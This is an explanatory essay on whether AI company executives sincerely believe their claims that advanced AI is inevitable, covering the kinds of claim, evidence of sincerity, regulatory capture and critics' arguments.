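# Do AI Executives Believe Their Own Claims That AI Is Inevitable?

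## What AI executives call inevitable, and what it means to believe it

The people who run artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and the investors who finance them, often tell the public that advanced AI will arrive whatever people choose to do, or that nobody can stop it. Such a statement is an inevitability claim. These claims are usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or about something beyond AGI that executives call "superintelligence" or "the singularity". Most of the speakers lead a handful of firms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models of the day. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, and Nvidia makes the chips that much of the industry runs on.

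There are three common explanations for why AI executives call AI inevitable. They may believe it, they may say it because it benefits them, or they may have come to believe it because it benefits them. Investors like outcomes that seem certain, and legislators seldom fight them. It matters which explanation is true because executives see unreleased models and internal test results before anyone else does, so their honest opinion is some evidence of where the technology is going. They are also among the people governments consult when deciding whether to slow AI development.

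Whether an executive believes the claim depends on which claim he made, and the word "inevitable" covers at least four.

### Four claims under one name

The simplest claim, the arrival claim, is that AGI, or something like it, will exist one day. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that his company was "now confident we know how to build AGI", one of many such remarks collected by Goldman (2025) in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. Taken literally, Altman claimed only that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and AGI will arrive only if somebody builds it. But OpenAI's founders set the company up to build AGI, so few readers will have stopped to consider the difference. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the claim in its strict form in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which called the creation of powerful AI "probably inevitable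 the instant humanity invented the transistor".

Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google and now invests in technology companies, said in April 2025 that AGI would come "within three to five years", which puts it between 2028 and 2030. This is the "soon" claim, which adds a date to the arrival claim. The date can be wrong even if AGI still arrives later. Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, had said AGI might come as early as 2025 or 2026. By the summer of 2026, some executives had moved from forecasting to announcing. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Altman and Musk both declared that the singularity, the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's improvement of itself, had arrived. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in May that humanity was in its "foothills". The scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, objected that none of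 the men had defined what they meant, which makes their announcements harder to check.

The claim that AI is "unstoppable" is a prediction about what people will choose, since nothing physical prevents a government from closing a data centre. Amodei wrote in his January essay that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable" because rival companies and authoritarian states would carry on. By September, though, he was calling on the industry to slow down. Marcus says people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that greed is the main reason they don't. The two disagree less than they seem to, since both think the obstacle is people's incentives. Marcus regards giving in to those incentives as a decision for which someone is to blame, while Amodei treats them as a condition that any realistic plan has to accept.

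The last claim is the "someone worse" claim, that if we do not build AI, worse people will. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, came close to making it on July 28, 2026, when, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, he presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against a future in which a handful of companies and governments hold control. He took its arrival for granted and argued about who should own it, but he did not go so far as to say that Meta's restraint would hand AI to someone worse. Amodei (2026) made the claim more directly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Only the second half of that sentence is a "someone worse" claim. The first half implies that holding back could prevent AI or at least delay it, and to that extent AI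 is not inevitable.

It also matters whose restraint the speaker means. One company's pause may change very little because competitors catch up, but that doesn't mean a pause by every company would change very little. If one fisherman stays in port, the fish stock stays about the same, but if the whole fleet does, the stock can recover. An executive can sincerely and correctly believe that his own company can't change the outcome, yet be wrong to think that all the companies together can't.

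Someone can accept some of the four claims and reject others. For example, they can expect AGI within five years but think governments could prevent it if they tried, or think that nobody will manage to halt the research but that it will fail. The record is also uneven across companies. In Goldman's survey of AGI talk, Microsoft appears as the publisher of a research paper that found "sparks of AGI" in GPT-4, an OpenAI model. That claim was about one model's abilities. It carried no chief executive's name and had no bearing on whether anyone could stop what came next.

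### Executives who reject the talk

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, is the most prominent dissenter, but he does not dissent from all four claims. The Week reports that he dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as "made up". *黄仁勋再批AI已拥有自主意识论* (宪瑞, 2026), a report on a Chinese games site, places what is probably the same remark in a July 2026 interview with the news outlet Axios and applies it only to AI consciousness. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that Huang thinks advanced AI will never come. In Axios' own account, *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he called predictions of the end of humanity and the loss of half of American jobs "complete nonsense".

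Jensen Huang is closer to his rivals on whether powerful AI will arrive than his tone suggests. "I guess someday we will have God AI", he said on the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang criticises the 'AI 'doomer narrative'*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*, he meant someday on a biblical or galactic scale. In September, at a conference in Los Angeles, he said that the age of superintelligence had already begun, if judged task by task. Kiến Thức's *Jensen Huang nói AI đã bước vào kỷ nguyên siêu trí tuệ*, which reported the remarks in Vietnamese, gives driving and protein analysis as his examples. He therefore rejects the claim that an all-powerful machine is coming soon, but holds that superintelligent machines for narrow tasks are already here.

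Huang's position on the "unstoppable" claim has to be inferred. He told Axios that frightened policymakers could slow the adoption of AI and cause the United States to lose its competitive edge, which suggests he thinks slowing AI is possible but a mistake.

Others have objected to AGI talk more broadly. Goldman reports that Andrew Ng, an AI pioneer, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, both called AGI "overhyped" in 2025. A few months after making his three-to-five-year prediction, Schmidt himself urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

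Part of this quarrel is about definitions. An early definition of AGI, which Goldman takes from the computer scientist Peter Voss, is a system that can learn to do any cognitive task a competent human can. OpenAI's charter defines it as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Amodei dislikes the term and writes instead of "powerful AI", which must be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, work alone for days or weeks at a time, and run in millions of copies. When Huang says superintelligence is here and Altman says the singularity is here, they are making different claims. Definitions can also have financial consequences. As of August 2025, a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have restricted Microsoft's access to future technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. An executive who privately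 believes the modest version of a claim, but lets an audience hear the grander one, misleads people without saying anything he thinks is false.

### Warnings and dates are separate matters

Amodei distinguishes the claim that powerful AI is coming from the warning that it could do terrible harm. In January he called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable", but in the same essay he dismissed the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. That autumn, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and said that the size of the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do. Huang, whose company's growth depends on AI becoming widespread, puts the chance that the world ends by 2030 at zero.

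Forecasts of dates are a third kind of statement, and they tend to sound more certain when other people repeat them. In his January essay, Amodei assumed a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few, and he said he was not claiming it would definitely come in one or two. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published as the essay came out, described this as his "strong belief" that the world would face such AI within a year or two. If the date passed without such AI, someone who had read only that summary would think Amodei's forecast had failed, though he had explicitly allowed for that outcome.

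Both sides of the argument about executives' sincerity treat evidence about one kind of statement as evidence about another. Critics show that frightening talk makes a product sound powerful and conclude that executives do not really expect AGI, but this is at most a reason to doubt the warnings. Defenders point out that Amodei was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, before Anthropic existed. That is decent evidence that his fears are real, but it has almost no bearing on whether he thinks AI is unstoppable. People make the same mistake with missed dates. Altman said in late 2024 that AGI might come in 2025, and by the summer of 2025 he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". This counts against the forecast and perhaps against the care he took over it, but people often make bad forecasts sincerely, and a missed date does not affect the claim that AGI will eventually arrive.

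An executive who warns that the technology he is building could be catastrophic has to explain why he is building it. That is hard if his restraint could prevent the danger, but if the technology will come anyway, he can say that he is making it safer than others would. So the executives who warn most loudly most need the "unstoppable" and "someone worse" claims, while Huang, who sees no catastrophe coming, can do without them.

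### Sincerity, lying and motivated belief

A speaker is sincere if he believes what he says, even if he is wrong or stands to gain from saying it. He lies if he says something he believes is false in order to make others believe it. An executive who predicts AGI by 2027, believes it and turns out to be wrong has not lied. In a good deal of business talk, the speaker has no settled opinion and says what the occasion calls for. He is insincere because he does not believe what he says, but he is not lying, because he has no contrary belief to hide.

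Belief also comes in degrees. Suppose an executive privately thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 but tells an audience that it will. Asking whether he "believes in AGI" would miss that he overstated his confidence. Unlike a bare slogan, Amodei's essay avoids this problem because he writes that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines.

Strategic messaging means saying something for its effect on an audience, whether or not the speaker believes it. Amodei describes his own essay as an attempt to jolt people awake, so he chose his words for their effect. That doesn't amount to admitting insincerity, because people who believe a building is on fire also choose their words for effect.

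A motivated belief is one that a person really holds, but holds partly because it benefits him. He need not be aware of this. He scrutinizes discouraging results more closely than encouraging ones, he spends his days with colleagues who have the same stake, and his conclusion feels to him like any other. He could truthfully say under oath that he believes it. The belief is still motivated, because he would have been less likely to hold it if his money and reputation had depended on something else.

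Belief and benefit are two separate questions, and they combine in four ways.

| | Saying it benefits the speaker | Saying it brings him nothing, or costs him |
|---|---|---|
| He believes it | A founder expects AGI and raises money by saying so | An engineer expects AGI, says so and loses a job over it |
| He does not believe it | A founder doubts AGI and raises money by promising it | An employee doubts AGI and repeats the company line out of habit |

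Proof that an executive profits from a claim doesn't show whether he believes it. A claim can be both sincere and profitable, and a motivated belief is both by definition. Yet people in this debate often infer what an executive believes from what he stands to gain. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a warning delivered from "a podium built out of venture capital", which is a fair remark about his position but isn't evidence of what he believes.

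*'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang said it "makes no sense to me" that people make end-of-the-world claims, and concluded that they must have ulterior reasons, though he said he did not know what those were. His suspicions had grown stronger over several months. On the January podcast, a host asked him whether the aim was regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to oversee, and he answered that he didn't know. By July he was telling Axios that some companies hoped for regulations to their own advantage. That may well be true of some of them. But people often believe things that make no sense to others, and a company that wants a favourable rule may also believe the reason it gives for wanting one.

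By the same reasoning, Huang would be insincere too. Nvidia's market value has climbed with demand for AI, and fear of AI could lead to restrictions that hurt sales. The Chinese report on his July interview draws this conclusion about him. It also says that Altman, Musk and Amodei exaggerate the danger to look like the only people fit to manage it. If profit proved insincerity, both camps would be insincere, as would everyone else who has sold something they believed in, so profit can't show who is lying.

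### How much a statement reveals

A motive does still matter as evidence, in a more limited way. It affects how much anyone can learn from hearing the claim.

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing when it is false, which makes it weak evidence of what they believe. An undated prediction on a conference stage carries almost no risk for the speaker. A dated prediction carries slightly more, because people may remember it. A statement in a prospectus (Form S-1), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, carries more risk still, because a false one brings legal liability.

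A costly signal is a sacrifice that someone would not make without the belief it expresses. The sacrifice must be greater for someone who lacks that particular belief than for someone who holds it. Amodei reports in his January essay that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they keep the pledge, it will cost them an enormous amount, and it is reasonable evidence that they do not care only about getting rich. But it is a poor signal that they believe AI is inevitable, because a founder who secretly expected the boom to collapse would expect to have less to give away and would find the pledge easier to make. Pledging also costs a founder little until he gives the money away.

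It is also hard to infer what executives believe from the money their companies give up. Amodei's November essay says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes does not, and sometimes has its hand forced in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. A sacrifice is not evidence of belief if it was forced or looked profitable in advance. Amodei notes that people told him Anthropic would suffer for criticising government policy, and that its valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it did so. Whether the criticism was a costly signal depends on what he expected when he made it, which the later rise in valuation cannot show.

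The likelihood ratio puts all this on one scale. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the speaker believes the claim than if he does not. To use it, an observer starts with the odds he would have given before seeing the evidence and multiplies:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if he believes ÷ probability if he does not)

The figures in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose an observer puts the odds that an executive believes AGI is inevitable at 1 to 1. The executive then tells investors in a funding pitch that it is inevitable. He would say this with probability 0.95 if he believed it, and with probability 0.90 if he didn't, because the claim helps him raise money. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. This raises the odds from 1 to about 1.06, and the probability that he is sincere from 50% to about 51%.

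Now suppose he writes the same sentence in a private note, with nobody to persuade. Believers do not always write such notes, so the probability that he would write it if he believed it is only 0.5. If he did not believe it, he would have little reason to write it, so that probability is 0.1. The ratio is 5, which turns even odds into 5 to 1 and raises the probability that he is sincere to 83%. A believer is much less likely to write the note than to make the pitch, but the note is far better evidence because the strength of evidence depends only on the ratio.

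A motive makes an executive who doesn't believe the claim more likely to make it. This pushes the ratio down towards 1, and at 1 the claim doesn't change how likely an observer should think it is that the executive is sincere. A motive therefore makes the claim weaker evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't make the claim evidence of lying.

An executive can reveal more about his belief by leaving the claim out of a pitch than by making it. With the same numbers, a believer leaves it out 5% of the time and an unbeliever 10%. The ratio for an omission is therefore 0.5, and the probability of belief falls from 50% to 33%, a change of about seventeen points compared with about one point when he makes the claim. This makes omissions worth noticing when the claim would have helped him. Repeating the claim adds little evidence. Ten pitches would raise the estimate to 63% if each were independent,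 but ten pitches from one slide deck should count as little more than one.

The starting point also matters. A sceptic who begins at 20% will go to about 21% after the pitch and 56% after the note. Two reasonable people can read the same private note, update correctly and still disagree. They can also disagree about the inputs. A note to a colleague may be meant to keep him from quitting, and if so, the executive did have someone to persuade and 0.1 is too low.

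None of this evidence shows whether a belief is motivated or disinterested. An executive who has persuaded himself writes the same private notes and makes the same sacrifices as one who reached his view with nothing at stake, so nearly all the evidence bearing on sincerity is about equally likely in either case. It helps more to know whether the belief came before the stake and whether it shifts with the speaker's interests, though even that can be hard to interpret. Altman backed away from the word "AGI" in the summer of 2025, when his company had good reason to avoid regulation, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, explained the change that way. But OpenAI also released GPT-5 around that time, and a sincere person might have dropped the word simply because the model disappointed many who had expected a breakthrough.

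## The case that the claims serve business interests

Critics of the AI industry point to what executives gain when people believe them, though few critics claim to know what executives privately think. The more executives gain from a claim, the less it reveals about what they believe. Claiming that AI is inevitable could benefit them in at least five ways, by attracting capital, recruiting staff, pushing customers to act sooner, discouraging regulators, and making them the obvious people to consult about any rules that governments do write.

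### How an inevitability claim could pay

AI companies need a great deal of capital. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that companies have made the promise of imminent AGI central to their pitch to investors. It wrote that talk of AGI gives AI a "veneer of inevitability", because if one company doesn't build it, another will. Fortune (2025) reported that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending, and that many researchers regard them as marketing spin.

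Someone who invests in an AI company is betting that the technology will arrive and that this company will profit from it. Suppose, for illustration, that an investor gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in time to matter to him, and gives the company a 10% chance of leading the market if it does. If the leader would be worth $10 trillion, the company's chance of becoming the leader is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × $10 trillion, or $200 billion. If the founder persuades him that AGI is certain to arrive in time, that figure rises to $1 trillion, though nothing about the company has changed. A careful investor would discount the founder's claim, knowing that the founder would make it whether or not it was true, but might still invest if he expected less careful people to follow and push up the price.

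Executives can then use the spending as an argument for the prediction, as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark did in October 2025. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) said the leading companies were "putting our money down on this prediction", with tens of billions of dollars that year and hundreds of billions the next. Critics see this as circular, and Hendrix (2026) says in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* that investment on this scale both requires hype and causes it to compound.

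Governments have paid for such promises too. According to the AI Now Institute, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The program promised general advances in the field but failed to meet its own goals.

The evidence on recruitment is thinner. Diehl's *AGI Discourse as Kayfabe* compares the industry to professional wrestling, where "kayfabe" means presenting staged events as real. It argues that the story of imminent AGI increasingly determines which research companies pursue and whom they hire, but it gives no hiring figures. Still, the claims could plausibly help companies recruit, especially the "someone worse" claim, because an engineer with doubts about the work can tell himself that someone less careful will take the job if he turns it down.

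The "soon" claim matters most with customers. A manager who is unsure about a new product can usually wait, since software tends to get better and cheaper. But if he thinks AI will transform his industry within two years, waiting looks reckless. Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and says it has worked brilliantly while harming the industries that seem most open to disruption. A manager is motivated by fear of falling behind his competitors, which is quite different from a fear of human extinction.

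Legislators who believe that AI is unstoppable have little reason to try to regulate it. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of a race to AGI, as though the race had its own momentum, gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use. Calling AI unstoppable also makes it harder to blame anyone when something goes wrong. A Georgetown University computer scientist wrote in the Catalan newspaper Ara in September 2026 that chief executives react to incidents involving their own products like outside observers of "an unstoppable force of nature". He noted that some people attribute this to marketing, while others think it is a normal response to a terrifying technology.

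Critics cite Europe as a place where this has already worked. Ruschemeier (2026), in *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, argues that hype creates pressure to act quickly, and that talk of an "AI race" between the United States, China and the European Union makes regulation look like a handicap. She grants that geopolitics, shifting majorities and economic trends also lie behind the EU's recent moves to loosen its rules. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* reports that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's language about existential risk and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. A few months later she pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence fits the critics' theory, but it doesn't show that the industry's message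 caused her to push for weaker rules. AlgorithmWatch doubts that the companies planned it in secret.

The forum essay *AGI Hype* argues that a company would want lawmakers to concentrate on AGI whatever it believed. If AGI doesn't arrive, the essay says, policies aimed at today's AI would restrict the companies, while policies aimed at AGI would let them profit from ordinary products with few guardrails. If AGI does arrive, nobody can tell how either kind of policy would affect the industry. Talking about AGI therefore looks like the better bet. But a company that really expected AGI would care a great deal about the rules that would apply if it arrived, since those rules could include a halt, and the essay leaves their effects out of its calculation. It also concedes that no analysis of incentives can prove intentions.

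Executives may also gain influence over the rules that do get written. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists covering the extinction warnings of September 2026 for assuming that the people making the technology know best. It quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and one of the industry's best-known critics, on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The AI Now Institute similarly complains that if AGI is expected to transform hospitals and schools, engineers are treated as the experts on them, while nurses, teachers and others who know their field well but don't build AI are treated only as people the change will affect.

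An executive who claims that AI is inevitable could make regulation look futile and also become a valued adviser on it. He can do both by saying that nobody can stop AI but that governments can influence how it is built. That position rules out a ban, which would hurt his company most, and leaves many technical questions on which he is well placed to advise. A sincere person who thought AI was unstoppable and dangerous would say the same.

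### Critics who want opposite things

Critics on the left complain that grand talk about the future distracts from present harm. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) says people are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Marx (2026), in the Zeteo essay *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says that stories of rogue AI impress investors and that the environmental damage the companies do is the greater threat. These critics generally want governments to regulate AI companies more, starting with the products they already sell.

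Critics on the right and in the industry say the companies want too much regulation. In October 2025, soon after Clark's essay appeared, David Sacks of the White House accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. JD Vance, the US vice president, made a milder charge in September 2026. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports that he found it "a little bit weird" for so many AI companies to ask for regulation, and said it came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse".

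Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, gave the fullest version of this argument in *Anthropic Armageddon*, published in the Washington Examiner in July 2026. He objects to three policies that Amodei supports. The first would let the federal government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller says only rich companies could afford the testing, and that it would push businesses away from open-source models and towards paying companies such as Anthropic. The second is a set of mandatory compliance rules, which Anthropic has the staff to follow but a ten-person start-up does not. The third is export controls on advanced chips, which Miller says have only spurred China to build up its own chip industry.

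The two groups also attack different claims. Miller attacks Amodei's warnings, which call for stronger rules. The AI Now Institute attacks the "unstoppable" claim as well, which suggests that rules are pointless. Both accusations may be fair, since a company could want strict rules for its rivals and none for itself. But if critics treat both support for regulation and opposition to it as proof of self-interest, nothing a company does could count as evidence against the accusation.

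Some of the accusers have money at stake. Hart-Landsberg writes in *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance* that Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, which has invested in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in xAI, and its founders are among the loudest opponents of AI regulation. Critics on the left usually have less to gain, though Marx hosts a podcast, *Tech Won't Save Us*, whose audience expects him to be sceptical.

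### Regulatory capture and its channels

Miller's charge is the classic form of regulatory capture, in which established companies support strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out. Economists trace this idea to George Stigler's work in 1971. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses a broader definition. It requires both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that brought it about. Weak rules, or no rules at all, can therefore count as capture.

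In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts to ask which channels of influence mattered most in AI policy. They chose mostly people in the United States and approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The table shows in how many interviews experts named each channel as important, where the study clearly states the number. The last column applies the typology to inevitability claims, which the study did not examine separately.

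| Type of influence | Main channels | Could an inevitability claim work this way? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy (13), procedural obstruction (1) | As a talking point for lobbyists |
| Incentive shaping | Donations and gifts (4), the revolving door between government and industry | Hardly, since these work through money and careers |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting (15), information management (9), information overload (1) | Yes, mainly through agenda-setting |
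| Cultural capture | Status (7), relationship networks, group identity | Yes, through status |
| Indirect capture | Academia (10), the media (7) | Yes, when journalists or academics repeat the claim |

Agenda-setting means influencing which questions policymakers consider. If they accept that AI is coming regardless, they stop asking whether to allow it and ask only how to adapt. The closest example in the interviews is companies' regular argument to policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an "AI arms race" with China. Executives' status can also influence policymakers. Experts described executives who dismiss outsiders as out of date and say that only "the builders" understand AI, and politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". A forecast of AGI from such an executive may carry weight before anyone has examined it.

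The interviews support the left's version of the charge more than the right's. Most experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. Another said that AI companies weren't yet trying to build such barriers because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses. That reason is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic are both planning enormous share sales.

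But most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured US policy, and Wei and colleagues caution against concluding that it had. Seventeen interviews can show which channels of influence experts worry about, but not how often those channels work or whether the executives using them are sincere. One expert said that companies sometimes support academics who already agree with them, "rather than paying them to change their view".

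Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly when companies make them. The French company Mistral is a complicated case. *Mistral boss says tech CEOs' obsession with AI outsmarting humans* (Hogg, 2025) reports that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called his American rivals' interest in superintelligence "very religious". According to two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded Mistral, had lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would exempt the company from some requirements. Mensch may be right about his rivals, but his company also had an interest in how AI was regulated.

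### What studies of the language show

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts that AI industry leaders published between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina first listed 19 people with power over how companies fund and build AI, including the heads of the leading AI developers, partners at four venture capital firms, Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk. From 32 eligible texts, he chose two each by the seven people who had written most on the subject. Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI run AI companies or divisions, while Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja are investors.

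He looked for excessive faith in technology as the solution to social problems. He labelled sentences that expressed or contradicted this faith, or that responded to concerns about AI, and counted them per 1,000 words, giving some kinds double weight. A text's score was its total for the faith minus its total against it.

Ten of the 14 texts combined a utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Five of the seven authors scored as more enthusiastic in their later text than in their earlier one. Pichai went from slightly critical in 2020 to strongly enthusiastic in 2025, when competition was much fiercer. But the authors varied widely, and Amodei's remarks to the 2023 AI Safety Summit scored as strongly critical.

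The study shows that this kind of talk is common among the people it covers and became more common as the money grew. The figure of ten in 14 is weaker evidence of inevitability claims than it seems, because a sentence calling technology the "primary" engine of progress received the same label as one calling it inevitable. The study has only two texts per author, so any change over time is a difference between two documents that may have had different audiences. Pérez-Urbina makes this point and warns against reading his scores as measures of belief. The study also includes nothing by Huang of Nvidia, Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI or Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

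Two of Pérez-Urbina's findings are less damning than they sound. All 13 texts that acknowledged a risk went on to justify it, play it down or propose a way to manage it, often with more technology. (The 14th, a manifesto by Andreessen, acknowledged no risks.) But a sincere executive who thought a risk was manageable would also say how to manage it. He also notes that 18 of the 19 did not sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and takes this as a sign that they disagreed with the dominant concern for safety at the time. But people have many reasons for not signing a letter, and signing one proves little; Musk, for example, signed it and founded xAI the same year.

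LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that many AI terms have a narrow technical meaning and a broader everyday one, and that companies benefit from the everyday meaning while keeping the technical one to fall back on. They call this "glosslighting". For example, "agent" suggests to most people something that forms intentions and acts on them, but to an engineer it may mean a program that calls a language model in a loop until it meets a stopping condition. The paper also argues that such evocative words make speculative futures feel concrete to investors and make products seem inevitable. It is a philosophical analysis with examples but no sample, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

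"General intelligence" is on their list too, and the rival definitions of AGI allow the same retreat. LaCroix and colleagues say explicitly that "strategic" use of a word does not require an intent to deceive, and that a speaker may sincerely hold one of its meanings. Their argument therefore explains how an inevitability claim could pay without anyone lying. (Luccioni works for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, so this paper has a tie to the industry as well.)

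Business leaders were making similar claims long before ChatGPT. In 2004 Paul Leonardi and Michele Jackson published a study of managers who justified corporate mergers as technologically inevitable. Mergers are a useful comparison because people clearly choose to make them. Calling a merger inevitable makes it harder for employees and shareholders to ask whether it was a good idea. But managers who believed that technology left them no choice would have said the same thing, so the study can show how the claim was useful but not whether the managers believed it.

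### Does danger advertise power?

The main reply to the critics is that most of the biggest companies haven't tried to sell AI by frightening people. The heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have mostly dismissed or played down extreme risks. The warnings have come mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If predicting catastrophe were such good marketing, one would expect more of it from the companies with the most to sell. Nvidia's market value rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release without any such warnings from its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

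Frightening the public is also an odd way to win customers, and it can backfire. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* says that AI founders now seem baffled when people believe such warnings. Fear also leads voters to demand restrictions, which may not be the ones a company wanted.

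Critics answer that warnings about AI's danger advertise its power. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues that companies seeking enormous sums must appear to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. He jokes that if AI could do that, it can surely handle your work emails. He says the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", and that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement.

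This answer partly meets the objection, because a warning can repel voters and still attract investors. But Serazio doesn't show that warnings have raised any company's sales or share price. He also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials show AI organising book clubs and helping children write fan letters, which suggests that companies don't expect talk of danger to sell AI to households.

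The reply based on the big companies' behaviour is also limited, because it applies to warnings of catastrophe and not to claims of inevitability. Huang says the age of superintelligence has begun, and Zuckerberg takes its arrival for granted, though neither predicts disaster. A customer who believes them has a reason to buy chips or build data centres now, even if he has never worried about extinction.

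## The case that executives believe what they say

Several of the people who now run AI companies predicted human-level AI, or warned about it, years before they could make much money from it. Defenders of the executives' sincerity often start with these dates, because the wish to sell something can't explain what a person said before he had anything to sell. They can also point to Amodei's lengthy explanation of why he thinks nobody can stop AI, since an informed person could hold most of his premises without being paid to.

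### What the founders said early on

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has the longest record of predictions. TIME reports that in 2011 he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%, and that he says he first made this prediction more than two decades ago. On the last day of 2011 he wrote that he was again leaving his forecast unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year. He also expected that within eight years someone would build a "proto-AGI", a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, but nobody had clearly done so by the end of 2019.

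DeepMind already existed when Legg wrote this, but Google didn't buy it until 2014, and before then talking about AGI did little for a scientist's reputation. Legg told TIME that a lot of people found it "completely bonkers". The only evidence for the earlier date is his own memory.

The evidence that Hassabis believes what he says is weaker, because his best-known early commitment to AGI was founding DeepMind, which also gave him a stake in the idea.

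Musk was warning about AI by 2014, a year before he helped to fund OpenAI and nine years before he founded xAI. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited him that year to a meeting with some of Facebook's researchers to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would think companies like his were about to do the world harm, so at least one head of a big technology company thought that frightening talk was bad for business.

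Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In June, when he was already helping to set up OpenAI, which opened that December, he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Both remarks are about danger, whereas he made the "unstoppable" claim privately, in an email to Musk the same year.

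Amodei's record begins in October 2013, when he joined a discussion of strategy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that worries about advanced AI. He was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, a year away from his first job in AI. In the summary that MIRI (2014) published, he is on the less worried side. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI described an AI that is built to maximise the number of smiling faces and covers the universe with them instead of making people happy. Amodei thought this kind of failure was implausible. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he guessed that Google might match the vision of the human brain "within 10 or 20 years".

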